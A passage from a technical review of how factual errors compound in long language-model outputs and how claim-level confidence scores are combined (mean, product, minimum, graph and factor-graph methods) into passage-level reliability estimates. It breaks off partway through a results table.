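Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no knowledge or planning. The model gets a list that assigns each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong.

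Most of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best, a 32-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, possibly because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes.

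To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, from none upwards, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than on turn 1, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too.

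Qwen3 models that reason before answering kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to get the task right rather than continue the pattern of earlier answers. Another possible explanation they give is that the models start each turn afresh, since their earlier reasoning is no longer in the conversation and their new reasoning doesn't refer back to earlier answers. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors, and asking models to check their previous total gave mixed results. Showing one model only its most recent turns helped.

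These results show that errors are not independent in the models that don't reason first, and the evidence is better than for biographies because the experimenters controlled the errors by planting them. The effect of earlier errors on later accuracy, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, lowers the expected fraction correct but not the chance of a perfect run, which depends only on accuracy after a clean history. That accuracy fell for the smaller models, so their chance of a perfect run shrinks faster than a constant error rate would predict. For the largest models it hardly changed over 100 turns.

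The study also shows how far the exponential can stretch. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, it can complete

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps before its chance of a perfect run drops to one half. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Razied complains that halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length a model can manage, but several halvings in a row add up to a great deal. In a version of the task with all the words given at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and still be right at least 80% of the time. With a constant, independent error rate, that would take an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 numbers, which would take about one in 1,900.

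Adding numbers from a list is very different from recalling facts about someone's life. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same effect in more realistic work. They read records of failed attempts at three sets of tasks for AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it, though they admit that these judgements are subjective. They did not test whether reasoning protects a model from a false sentence it has already written in a biography.

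### Recovering from a mistake

According to Arbuzov and colleagues, the writer Gwern replied in the forum discussion that LeCun is "trivially wrong" because inner monologue works. A model that reasons in writing can correct an earlier wrong answer, so its chance of ending up right can rise as the text gets longer.

Dziri and colleagues allow for recovery in their second proof, about tasks in which each step starts from the result of the one before. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and let c be the most that the chance of getting back to the right result can be after a mistake. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

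sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c.

As a task gets longer, this upper limit approaches c / (c + ε) rather than zero. If the chance of a mistake (ε) and the chance of recovery (c) are both 5%, it approaches 50%. If the chance of recovery is only 0.1%, it approaches 2%.

The dispute is therefore about the size of c. Dziri and colleagues expect it to be tiny because they assume a model reaches the right result by luck. That was reasonable for 2023 models. In one of their tests, 82.3% of correct final answers followed working with at least one error, but they attribute this to memorised products rather than to the model catching its mistakes. A model that checks its work, or has a program to check it, should do much better than luck. Miranda proposes comparing a model of this kind with LeCun's formula on systems that include a proof checker, but reports no results yet.

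For a passage of facts, recovering from an error helps less than this debate suggests. A sum is right if its last line is right, but a wrong birthplace in a biography stays wrong even if every later sentence is correct. Returning to the truth raises the expected fraction of correct claims, but it raises the probability that every claim is correct only if the model fixes the false sentence before anyone reads it. A model can do that by drafting in a hidden chain of thought or revising its answer, and then the relevant length is that of the finished text, not of everything the model wrote.

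### Drifting out of tolerance

A reader may also accept a text with small errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, July 2026), a mathematical analysis, counts an output as a failure if its distance from a reference answer exceeds a tolerance η. The distance measures how much the two texts differ. If it compares meanings, a paraphrase of the reference answer has a distance of zero.

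Suppose an editor allows a biography 10 points of error, where a wrong profession costs 12 points and a wrong date costs 4. A wrong profession sinks the text at once. Two wrong dates leave it acceptable with 8 points, but a third takes it to 12. Majumdar's bound covers both ways of failing. If ε is the smallest chance, at any step, of an error that would use up the whole tolerance by itself, then for an output of L steps

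P(within tolerance) ≤ γ(L) × e^(−εL).

The second factor covers errors such as stating the wrong profession. The first, γ(L), is at most 1 and gets smaller as lesser errors use up the tolerance.

The proof doesn't require independent errors or a constant error rate. It does assume that later text never undoes an earlier error and that the penalties for errors add up. These two assumptions rule out recovery. It also assumes that a small difference in meaning changes the next token's probabilities only slightly, while a large one changes them noticeably. The result is a version of the floor argument that allows minor mistakes. Like the original, it limits how good a long text can be if the floor exists, but doesn't establish that the floor exists.

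Majumdar defines γ(L) as an average over all outputs, which can give an invalid upper bound. Suppose there are twenty independent claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being correct, no errors are allowed, and each claim counts as one step. If the average includes outputs that have already failed, the bound is 0.23, below the true probability of 0.36. Averaging only over outputs still within tolerance fixes this and gives a bound of e⁻¹, or 0.37.

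Majumdar argues that errors do more damage in poetry, where distant words depend on each other, than in code, where most links are local. But the proof for code shows only that γ(L) falls no faster than exponentially, which is true of any text under these definitions. More usefully, Majumdar shows that finding and correcting errors during writing can never lower γ(L). This works best when errors can be spotted locally. A biography is probably a good candidate, because many factual claims can be looked up one at a time.

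How the number of accepted errors grows with length matters as much as how large it is. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at most two errors falls from 92% for 20 claims to 12% for 100. If the editor instead accepts one error for every ten claims, the chance of passing rises from 92% to 99%, because the fraction correct stays closer to its average in a longer text. That benefit disappears when errors share a cause. In the earlier example, where the model makes few errors on nine subjects in ten and many on the tenth, the chance is about 90% at either length, since nearly all the passages that fail are about the subjects with many errors.

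### How fast a clean passage becomes unlikely

The chance that a passage has no errors can only fall as claims are added, because a longer passage is error-free only if its beginning is. The table compares how fast this chance falls with independent errors at a 5% rate and in the same shared-cause example, where 99% of claims are true for familiar subjects and 59% for unfamiliar ones. The average error rate is 5% in both cases.

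| Claims | Clean, independent errors | Clean, shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 86% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% |
| 50 | 8% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 33% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 12% |

In the shared-cause column, almost every passage about an unfamiliar subject contains an error within the first ten claims. Passages still free of errors after that are nearly all about familiar subjects, so the chance that a passage is error-free falls by only about 1% with each further claim, halving every 69 claims instead of every 13 or 14. If the model made no errors on some subjects, this chance would never drop below the share of passages about those subjects.

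LeCun's account of errors fits this pattern better than his formula. In the interview with Lex Fridman, he says that developers can fine-tune a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that it will fail on a long tail of unusual ones. If so, e is small for most questions and large for the rest, and using one average e in (1 − e)^n makes long answers to common questions look far less reliable than they are.

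Other factors have the opposite effect. GPT-4o apparently stated its most reliable facts first in the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied. If the same happens in passages that are still free of errors, their chance of staying error-free will fall faster with each new claim, and a rate measured on short answers will be too optimistic for long ones.

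## Averages, minimums and products: the combining rules in use

Most methods average the claim scores to get a passage score. Others take the lowest score, multiply the scores, or drop the weak claims before averaging. These rules can give very different numbers for the same passage because they estimate different things. Some of them don't estimate any of the five targets.

### Six rules and one list of scores

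Take a passage with five claims whose calibrated scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by n | 0.88 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the n-th root | 0.87 |
| Rank-weighted mean | Average with more weight on low scores (here 5 for the lowest, then 4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.83 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 0.60 |
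| Product | Multiply the scores | 0.50 |
| Mean after dropping weak claims | Average the scores above a cutoff (here 0.70) | 0.96 |

The arithmetic mean of the claims' confidence scores estimates the expected fraction of claims that are correct. This requires calibrated scores but not independent errors, since dependence doesn't change an expectation. If each score is weighted by its claim's importance, the mean estimates the importance-weighted fraction instead.

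The product of the claim scores estimates the probability that every claim in the passage is true. This estimate is right if the claims have no residual dependence, or if each score is the probability that a claim is true given that all earlier claims are true.

The minimum is the highest value the all-correct probability can have. For this list, the Fréchet bounds are 0.42 and 0.60, and the probability reaches 0.60 only if the weakest claim is false whenever any other claim is. Using the minimum therefore assumes the strongest possible positive dependence, while the product assumes independence. If errors share a cause, the all-correct probability probably lies between the two. That range is fairly narrow here, from 0.50 to 0.60, but for the biography with twenty claims at 0.95 it runs from 0.36 to 0.95, which is too wide to be much use.

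The geometric mean doesn't estimate any of the targets. It is the score that would give the same product if every claim had it, so it ranks passages with the same number of claims exactly as the product does. But it doesn't account for how many claims there are. If the passage had ten claims, with each of the five scores appearing twice, the product would fall to 0.25 but the geometric mean would still be 0.87. The arithmetic mean and the minimum wouldn't change either.

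The rank-weighted mean is a compromise between the mean and the minimum. Its weights depend on how doubtful each claim is, not on how much the claim matters, so it isn't an importance-weighted fraction.

Dropping weak claims changes the passage. Here, 0.96 estimates the expected fraction of the four remaining claims that are correct, so it would be misleading as a score for the original five. The dropped claim was also more likely to be true than false.

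None of the six rules gives the chance of at most k errors. If errors are independent, readers can calculate it from the scores by adding the probabilities of each number of errors from 0 to k, which gives 0.93 here for at most one error. Whether the passage as a whole is true also depends on how its claims are connected, which their separate scores don't measure.

### The rules on real answers

Bouchard and colleagues compared four of these rules: the mean, the geometric mean, the minimum and a rank-weighted mean. Five models wrote biographies of 500 people and answers about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The answers had about 25 claims each. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the claims against Wikipedia, and each answer's grade was the share of its claims that passed.

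They then measured how closely the combined scores followed the grades, using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation. With the best scoring method for each model, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.74 on biographies and between 0.37 and 0.62 on science and geography. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in accuracy that the scores account for, which is about 55% at 0.74 but only 14% at 0.37. The 0.62 was for GPT-4o-mini, using a method that compares whole answers without splitting them. The best average of claim scores for that model reached 0.61.

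The plain mean did best overall. The geometric mean and the rank-weighted mean were close behind, and switching to either one helped in roughly a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method. Using the minimum instead lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

The minimum probably did badly because most answers contained several errors. GPT-4o got 79% of its biography claims right, so a typical biography of 24 claims had about five errors. Almost every answer then has at least one doubtful claim, and the lowest score does little to distinguish an answer with two errors from one with ten. The minimum also depends on one noisy score, while the mean uses all of them. Bouchard and colleagues still suggest the minimum for high-risk uses, where flagging any doubtful claim matters more than estimating average accuracy.

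The choice of combining rule mattered less than how well the claim scores suited the material. One scorer rates claims by their agreement with ten other answers. For Llama 4, the average of these scores had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on biographies but only 0.09 on science and geography. The scores' ability to separate true claims from false ones declined much less. A randomly chosen true claim outscored a randomly chosen false one 79% of the time on biographies and 67% on the other topics.

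Bouchard and colleagues suggest that averaging may compound the noise in the claim scores. But averaging normally cancels noise that varies from claim to claim, so the problem is more likely noise that raises or lowers all the scores in an answer together. The science and geography answers may also have differed less in accuracy than the biographies did. Bouchard and colleagues chose the science and geography topics with the longest Wikipedia articles, so the models probably knew most of them about equally well, whereas the biographies covered both famous and obscure people.

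### A yardstick that favours the mean

The grade in this comparison is a mean of claim labels, which is what the mean of the scores estimates. The other rules don't estimate that quantity, so they were at a disadvantage. The result shows that the mean is a good choice for estimating the fraction of claims that are correct, but not that it is better at finding answers with no errors.

A researcher would test that by checking whether answers with higher scores are more often entirely correct. These answers are poorly suited to the test because few of them are likely to be error-free. If errors were independent, only about one in 300 of GPT-4o's biographies would be error-free, although clustering would raise that proportion. The comparison also left out the product, the only rule that directly estimates the probability that every claim is correct.

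Correlation doesn't test calibration either, since halving every score leaves the correlation unchanged. PageRank, for example, scores a claim by its position in a network of claims and answers. For GPT-4o-mini's biographies, the average PageRank score had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy, but the claim scores had a calibration error of 0.63. The scores were close to zero, although 65% of the claims were true.

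That may not matter to a company with 1,000 answers and time to check 50, since it only needs to know which answers look worst. But a lawyer deciding whether to file one document needs to know how likely that document is to contain an error.

In a separate test, Bouchard and colleagues dropped weak claims to improve the text. When they removed the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%, but out of every 100 claims, the cutoff removed about 27 true ones along with 23 false ones. The cutoff also gives no guarantee for a particular passage, which would require choosing it in a different way.

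### Averaging over answers as well as claims

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Luq*, average at three levels. A model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a classifier then compares every sentence of each answer with the other answers. If a is the classifier's raw score for "supports" and b is its raw score for "contradicts", the sentence's support from another answer is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

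Averaging over the sentences shows how well one answer supports another. Averaging over the other answers then gives a confidence score for a single answer. Averaging these confidence scores over all the answers and subtracting the result from 1 gives an uncertainty score for the prompt.

Because of that last step, the score is the same whichever answer the user receives. It can reflect ignorance of the topic, which makes all the answers vary, but not an error in only one of them. This limitation may matter little for biographies, where differences between subjects seem to cause much of the clustering. Zhang and colleagues found that the models wrote more accurate and more consistent biographies of people who appear more often in Wikipedia.

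They compared the uncertainty score with FActScore for one answer to each prompt. The correlation ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and was negative because more uncertain answers were less accurate. GPT-4 declined to answer 13% of the prompts and was mostly accurate on the rest, so its accuracy varied less between answers. A better model can therefore show a weaker correlation even if its uncertainty scores are no worse.

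For three open models, Zhang and colleagues also tested a score based on the product of all the token probabilities in an answer. Its correlation with FActScore was −0.17 to −0.29, compared with −0.72 to −0.78 for Luq. The product reflects how likely the exact wording is rather than whether the answer is true.

Zhang and colleagues aimed to rank answers, not to produce calibrated scores, but subtracting each model's average uncertainty from 100 gives a figure within about six points of its average FActScore for all six models. For GPT-4 the two figures are 79.2 and 80.8, and for Gemini 1.0 Pro they are 38.3 and 43.2. This is encouraging, but two averages can agree even when many individual scores are far too high or too low.

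### Theme weights that cancel out

A long answer can cover several themes, and a few stray remarks could distort an average. *AGSC* (2026) tries to prevent this in two ways, the first of which is to choose which sentences to count. If the classifier finds that the other answers mostly neither support nor contradict a sentence, the program compares the average probabilities of support and contradiction. If they differ by more than 0.1, it splits the sentence into atomic facts and scores those. Otherwise it skips the sentence as irrelevant.

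The program then groups the remaining units by theme. A unit can belong partly to several themes, and its memberships add up to 1. Let uᵢ be the uncertainty of unit i, and let gᵢₖ be its membership in theme k. The size of a theme and its average uncertainty are

Mₖ = g₁ₖ + … + gₙₖ and Uₖ = (g₁ₖu₁ + … + gₙₖuₙ) / Mₖ.

The final score weights each of the m themes by its size:

U = (M₁U₁ + … + MₘUₘ) / n.

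But Mₖ cancels. Multiplying a theme's average by its size gives back the theme's total, and adding up the totals gives the total uncertainty of all the units, because each unit's memberships add up to 1. The final score is therefore

U = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n,

which is the plain mean. For example, take an answer with eight claims about a person's career, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, and two about their childhood, each with an uncertainty of 0.6. Weighting by theme gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The plain average of the ten claims is also 0.20.

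The published results don't fit this formula. For answers by GPT-4.1-mini, the correlations with FActScore were as follows, with minus signs left out:

| Version | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| No grouping by theme | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Each unit in only one theme | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| No choice of which sentences to split or skip | 0.51 | 0.29 |

With the same unit scores, the first three rows should be identical in each column. Either the software does something that the formula leaves out or something else differed between the runs. An appendix to *AGSC* gives a possible explanation. In its example about the film *Black Swan*, a sentence about the cast counts as well supported because the program compares it mainly with sentences about the cast in another answer. The formulas compare each unit with whole answers, so this narrower comparison would change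 the unit scores before they are combined.

So these results are weak evidence for weighting by theme. The full method still did well, with a correlation of 0.71 on GPT-4.1-mini's biographies, compared with 0.57 for a version of Luq that scores atomic facts. It also took about 60% less time because it splits far fewer sentences.

On biographies, the choice of which sentences to split or skip made the larger difference. But skipping can keep a false claim from affecting the passage's score. If a model invents an exhibition for a little-known painter, the other answers may neither support nor contradict it, and the program could skip it as irrelevant.

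### A distribution instead of one number

*Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores a long answer with a set of probabilities instead of a single number. An evaluator gives a probability to each of several levels of correctness, for example from 0 to 5. The model's confidence is a second set of probabilities for the same levels, and calibration is how closely the two sets agree. The paper uses discrete levels because people tend to judge more accurately with them than on a continuous scale.

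A distribution of scores can distinguish answers that have the same average. One answer might be certain to get a 3, while another is equally likely to get a 1 or a 5, so only the second could turn out to be excellent or terrible. Similarly, dependence among errors leaves the average unchanged but can make very bad passages far more common.

A rating from 0 to 5 is not an error count, so the probability of a 5 equals the probability that every claim is correct only if the evaluator gives a 5 to all error-free answers and no others. Claim scores alone don't determine the distribution of ratings, because it also depends on how errors occur together. Estimating it requires either the whole answer or claim scores plus assumptions about dependence.

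### When the average includes the model's working

Averaging raises a new problem with reasoning models, which can write far more working than answer. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, extracted claims from six models' answers to factual questions. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, writes long chains of reasoning. Extracting claims from its full text produced many intermediate steps with poorly calibrated scores, and averaging all the scores "dilutes the final-answer signal".

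If 30 claims in the reasoning have an average score of 0.80 and two claims in the final answer each score 0.30, the mean of all 32 is 0.77. Raising the two final scores to 0.90 lifts the mean only to 0.81. From the mean alone, a user would hardly notice the difference between an answer that is probably wrong and one that is probably right.

Abbasli and colleagues recommend taking claims only from the final answer, and report that this consistently helped, but give no figures. The recommendation makes sense even if every score is calibrated, because a model's reasoning may include a wrong date that the final answer leaves out. The low score for that date would be correct but irrelevant to what the user reads. The reasoning can still be useful evidence about the final answer, but it shouldn't count as part of the passage.

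### Mathematical solutions

An error in one step of a mathematical solution can invalidate every step after it. Researchers therefore train models, usually called process reward models, to score each step, and combine the scores to judge the whole solution. The right way to combine them depends on what a step's score means.

If each step in a three-step solution has a 0.9 chance of being valid when the steps before it are valid, the whole solution is valid with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73.

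| Meaning of a step's score | Scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the step is valid if the earlier ones are | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance that this step and all earlier ones are valid | 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product is the right rule, by the chain rule. If each score is instead the probability that every step so far is correct, the product counts early doubts again at every later step, while the minimum and the last score are both right. People who disagree about which rule is best may therefore be interpreting the scores differently.

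Published definitions don't always settle this. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines a step's score by whether the step is correct, logical and follows from the earlier steps, which could fit either row. It tries the minimum, the last step's score and the average. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the product. Its verifier is given the problem and every step so far, but that doesn't mean its scores assume the earlier steps are valid.

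Lightman and colleagues (2023) found the minimum and the product equally good, according to *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024). That later study got a different result with a verifier trained on step labels that a model had produced automatically. The minimum and the product did poorly, while rules that emphasise high scores did much better. One of these is simply the highest step score. Another is the mean of the odds,

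[p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ/(1 − pₙ)] / n.

Among the five scores used earlier, the claim at 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1 and contributes more than half of the total, while the claim at 0.60 contributes less than 1%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a single bad step ruins a solution. A likely explanation is that automatic labels are noisy, so the verifier often gives valid steps low scores, and a rule that takes the lowest score mostly picks out false alarms.

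*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) uses the geometric mean as a milder alternative to the minimum, on the grounds that a low-scoring step makes a mistake more likely but doesn't prove that the whole chain is wrong. The geometric mean also keeps long solutions from scoring lower just because they have more steps. But if each extra step adds a chance of error, longer solutions should score lower.

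*PRISM* (2026) gives the final answer priority over the steps. A verifier marks each step as correct, neutral or incorrect and then checks the final answer separately. The score stays below 0.3 if the verifier judges the answer wrong and is at least 0.5 if it judges the answer right, in which case better step marks raise it further. The step marks can only change how a solution ranks among others whose answers received the same judgment.

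This rule suits a problem with one final answer, where the model may make an error and later correct it. A biography has no final claim that settles whether the rest is right. A dosage leaflet is closer to the single-answer case, since a similar rule could cap its score whenever a checker finds the dose wrong, however accurate the background is.

People mostly use these step scores to pick the best of several solutions to one problem, so a combining rule can work well without giving a usable probability. For example, a rule that gives three solutions 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01 still picks the best one if their true chances of being right are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

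### A benchmark with exact answers

Testing a rule against the probability that every claim is correct requires reliable labels for every claim. With 25 claims per answer, a checker that wrongly rejects 2% of true claims would reject at least one claim in about 40% of fully correct answers. The measured fraction of correct claims would fall by only two percentage points, so the usual comparisons with that fraction can tolerate label noise that would make a test of the product unreliable.

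SALT, Amit and colleagues' benchmark, avoids the problem. It has six kinds of generated task, including the DNA task above, and each question has exactly one correct long answer. A program can compare every unit of a model's answer with the key, so nobody has to split the text into claims or ask a second model to judge them. Researchers can also generate as many new questions as they need, so models can't succeed by memorising answers.

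With this kind of data, a researcher could compare the mean of the scores with the true fraction correct, and the product with the share of answers that are perfect. If the product were lower than that share even though the unit scores were calibrated, that would show residual dependence. The researcher could also vary answer length to see whether the gap grows.

Amit and colleagues used SALT to test how well confidence scores identify errors in units of different sizes. Across more than 50 models, they found that the scores largely failed to rank the smallest units but separated good lines from bad ones more clearly. A combined score can therefore be informative even when the scores for single items are poor. An editor may be able to use it to choose which paragraph to check, but not to find which claim in that paragraph is wrong.

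They also found that step-by-step reasoning made answers more accurate but made confidence scores worse at ranking right items above wrong ones. The mean score can still be close to the true fraction of correct claims if the scores are right on average, but dropping weak claims works only if false claims tend to score lower than true ones.

The main limitation of SALT is that its tasks don't require a model to recall facts about the world. A combining rule that works on SALT could still fail on biographies, where a single gap in the model's knowledge can cause several errors.

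## Scores that use the links between claims

Every combining rule so far uses only a list of scores and ignores which claims are related. If a passage wrongly calls a violinist a painter, the low score for that claim doesn't affect the scores of later claims about exhibitions and galleries. Some newer methods use links between claims, or between claims and other texts. A method can use these links to make each claim's score more accurate or to model how often claims fail together. More accurate scores may reduce residual dependence, but if some remains, calculating the probability that every claim is correct requires a model of joint failure.

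### Asking about each claim outside the passage

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) starts from a weakness of agreement scores. If a model makes the same early mistake in most of its samples, the samples support one another's false details. For example, a Llama model wrote five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, and three of them called him an Irish architect. One of those three made eleven claims, including claims about an architecture firm and two awards, and all of them were false.

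Their method questions the model about each claim separately. The model first writes five passages and splits them into claims. For each claim, it writes up to three questions that the claim answers, such as "What is Rory Byrne's profession?" It then answers each question several times in a new session, without seeing the passage. Finally, it estimates how strongly the answers contradict the claim and the claims before it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The faithfulness of claim i is

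F(cᵢ) = 1 − (average contradiction over the questions about claim i).

In the Byrne example, one answer was "architect" and two were "civil engineer". The model rated their contradiction with the claim at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, so the faithfulness is 1 − 2.5/3, or 0.17. These ratings are noisy, since "architect" agrees with the claim but was still rated 0.5.

An unfaithful claim also lowers trust in later claims, by an amount that fades with distance. The total penalty on claim i is

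W(cᵢ) = [1 − F(cᵢ)] + [1 − F(cᵢ₋₁)]e^(−λ) + [1 − F(cᵢ₋₂)]e^(−2λ) + …,

where λ sets how fast it fades. If S(cᵢ) is the share of sampled passages that support the claim, the printed formula for its uncertainty is

U(cᵢ) = S(cᵢ) × W(cᵢ).

This formula can't be right as printed. Take four claims, of which only the second is unfaithful, and let the penalty halve with each claim (λ = 0.69):

| Claim | Faithfulness F | Penalty W | Support S | Printed uncertainty S × W | A possible confidence score S × e^(−W) |
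|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No sample supports the fourth claim, yet its printed uncertainty is zero, the lowest possible value. Raising support for the second claim from 0.6 to 1 would raise its uncertainty from 0.48 to 0.80. The Byrne example in an appendix to *IUQ* shows the intended behaviour, in which low faithfulness "down-weights" the support and makes the claim more uncertain. The last column of the table shows one simple way to get that behaviour, though it doesn't come from the paper.

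Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 people and 50 LongFact topics. They measured how often a randomly chosen true claim gets a better score than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over the models, IUQ scored 0.864 on biographies, compared with 0.833 for plain sample agreement, and 0.740 on LongFact, compared with 0.723. For four of the models, they also compared several ways of passing the penalty on:

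| Version | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement alone | 0.825 | 0.717 |
| IUQ, no penalty passed to later claims | 0.849 | 0.733 |
| IUQ, exponential fading | 0.856 | 0.738 |
| IUQ, linear fading | 0.835 | 0.731 |
| IUQ, running total with no fading | 0.812 | 0.727 |

About three quarters of the improvement over agreement comes from questioning the model about each claim. The fading penalty adds only 0.007 and 0.005, and most of that comes from one model, Gemma-3. On biographies, a penalty that never fades does worse than agreement alone. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that an error in GPT-4o's biographies was related to the next claim but not detectably to later ones.

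Fan and colleagues also tried to show that the order of the claims matters by comparing the answers with the claims after claim i instead of those up to and including it. On biographies, this lowered the results by 1.0 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. But as described, the reversed version also leaves out claim i. An answer about someone's profession is most useful for checking the claim about that profession, so losing that comparison could explain the drop even if order didn't matter.

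IUQ uses a link between claims to improve the scores of individual claims, but it doesn't model how errors occur together. Its scores are also poorly suited to being multiplied into a passage score. By the chain rule, the score for claim 3 should be the probability that it is true given that claims 1 and 2 are true. IUQ instead lowers that score because claim 2 may be false. Multiplying the scores would count the doubt about claim 2 in its own score and again in the scores of claims 3 and 4.

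### A graph of claims and answers

In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues score a claim using the other claims that appear with it. They sample five or ten answers to a prompt, split some of them into claims and merge the duplicates. A model then judges whether each answer supports each claim. Each "yes" becomes a line in a graph that has answers on one side and claims on the other.

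The number of lines at a claim, divided by the number of answers, is simply its agreement score. The graph contains more information than that, because it also shows which other claims appear in the same answers. The measure that worked best was closeness. In a connected graph, the closeness of a claim is

(number of other nodes) / (sum of the shortest distances to them),

where a node is a claim or an answer and each line has length 1. A correction handles graphs that fall into separate pieces.

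Suppose three answers about a violinist produce four claims:

| Claim | Answers that support it | Agreement | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a violinist | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| She was born in Zurich | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| She studied in Vienna | 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| She opened a gallery | 3 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The last two claims have the same agreement score, but the Vienna claim is closer to the rest of the graph. It comes from an answer that gives the same birthplace as another answer, while the answer with the gallery claim shares only her profession with the others. Closeness therefore makes some use of how errors cluster, since a claim looks more doubtful if it comes from an answer that has less in common with the others.

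Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3 on biographies and on passages about various other subjects. Closeness separated true claims from false ones better than agreement did in all twelve comparisons, by 1.6 to 5.7 points on the same scale as above. Some of this advantage probably comes from breaking ties, because five answers allow only a few different agreement scores. The advantage shrank in every case when they used ten answers instead of five. Betweenness, another graph measure, counts how many shortest paths run through a claim, and it did worse than agreement every time.

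The advantage was much less clear in 2026 tests by Fan and colleagues. Closeness averaged 0.841 on biographies, compared with 0.833 for agreement. On LongFact it averaged 0.714, compared with 0.723, and scored lower than agreement for five of the six models. These tests used newer models and different topics, so they don't contradict the earlier results, but they suggest that closeness is a small improvement that depends on the material.

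Closeness isn't a probability either. All three answers support the claim that she was a violinist, yet its closeness is 0.67, and the value changes with the size and shape of the graph. Before multiplying or averaging closeness scores, one would have to convert them into probabilities using claims already checked for accuracy. Even then, each claim would have only its own probability, with no measure of how likely claims are to be wrong together. Jiang and colleagues say that their method assumes claims can be separated from their context, and they leave dependent claims to future work.

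### A joint distribution over claims and evidence

In *FactReasoner*, Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) build a joint probability distribution that links claims through outside evidence. Their program splits a response into claims, retrieves documents about them from Wikipedia or Google, and treats each claim and document as a variable that is either true or false. They give each claim a starting probability of 0.5 of being true, because they assume nothing about the response, and give each document from a reliable source 0.99.

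A language model then judges whether a document supports or contradicts a claim, and with what probability p. Each judgement becomes a factor, a small table of weights for the four possible combinations:

| Document | Claim | Weight if it supports the claim | Weight if it contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | p | 1 − p |
| True | False | 1 − p | p |
| False | True | p | p |
| False | False | p | p |

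The probability of each way of labeling every claim true or false is the product of its weights and starting values, divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find the probability that one claim is true, the program adds up the probabilities of all the labelings in which it is true.

In the paper's own example, one document supports a claim with p = 0.8 and another contradicts it with p = 0.9. If the claim is true, the first document contributes 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the second contributes 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108. If the claim is false, they contribute 0.206 and 0.9. The claim's probability is therefore

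(0.8 × 0.108) / (0.8 × 0.108 + 0.206 × 0.9) ≈ 0.32.

When a third document contradicts the second, the claim's probability rises to 0.59.

Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, using Wikipedia as the source. The first version links each claim only to the documents retrieved for it. The second links every claim to every document, and the third also links documents to each other. The table gives results with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. F1 measures how well a method finds the supported claims without including unsupported ones, and a perfect score is 1. The last column is the average gap between the estimated and the true fraction of supported claims.

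| Method | F1 | Average error in the fraction supported |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Each claim with its own documents | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Every claim with every document | 0.83 | 0.11 |
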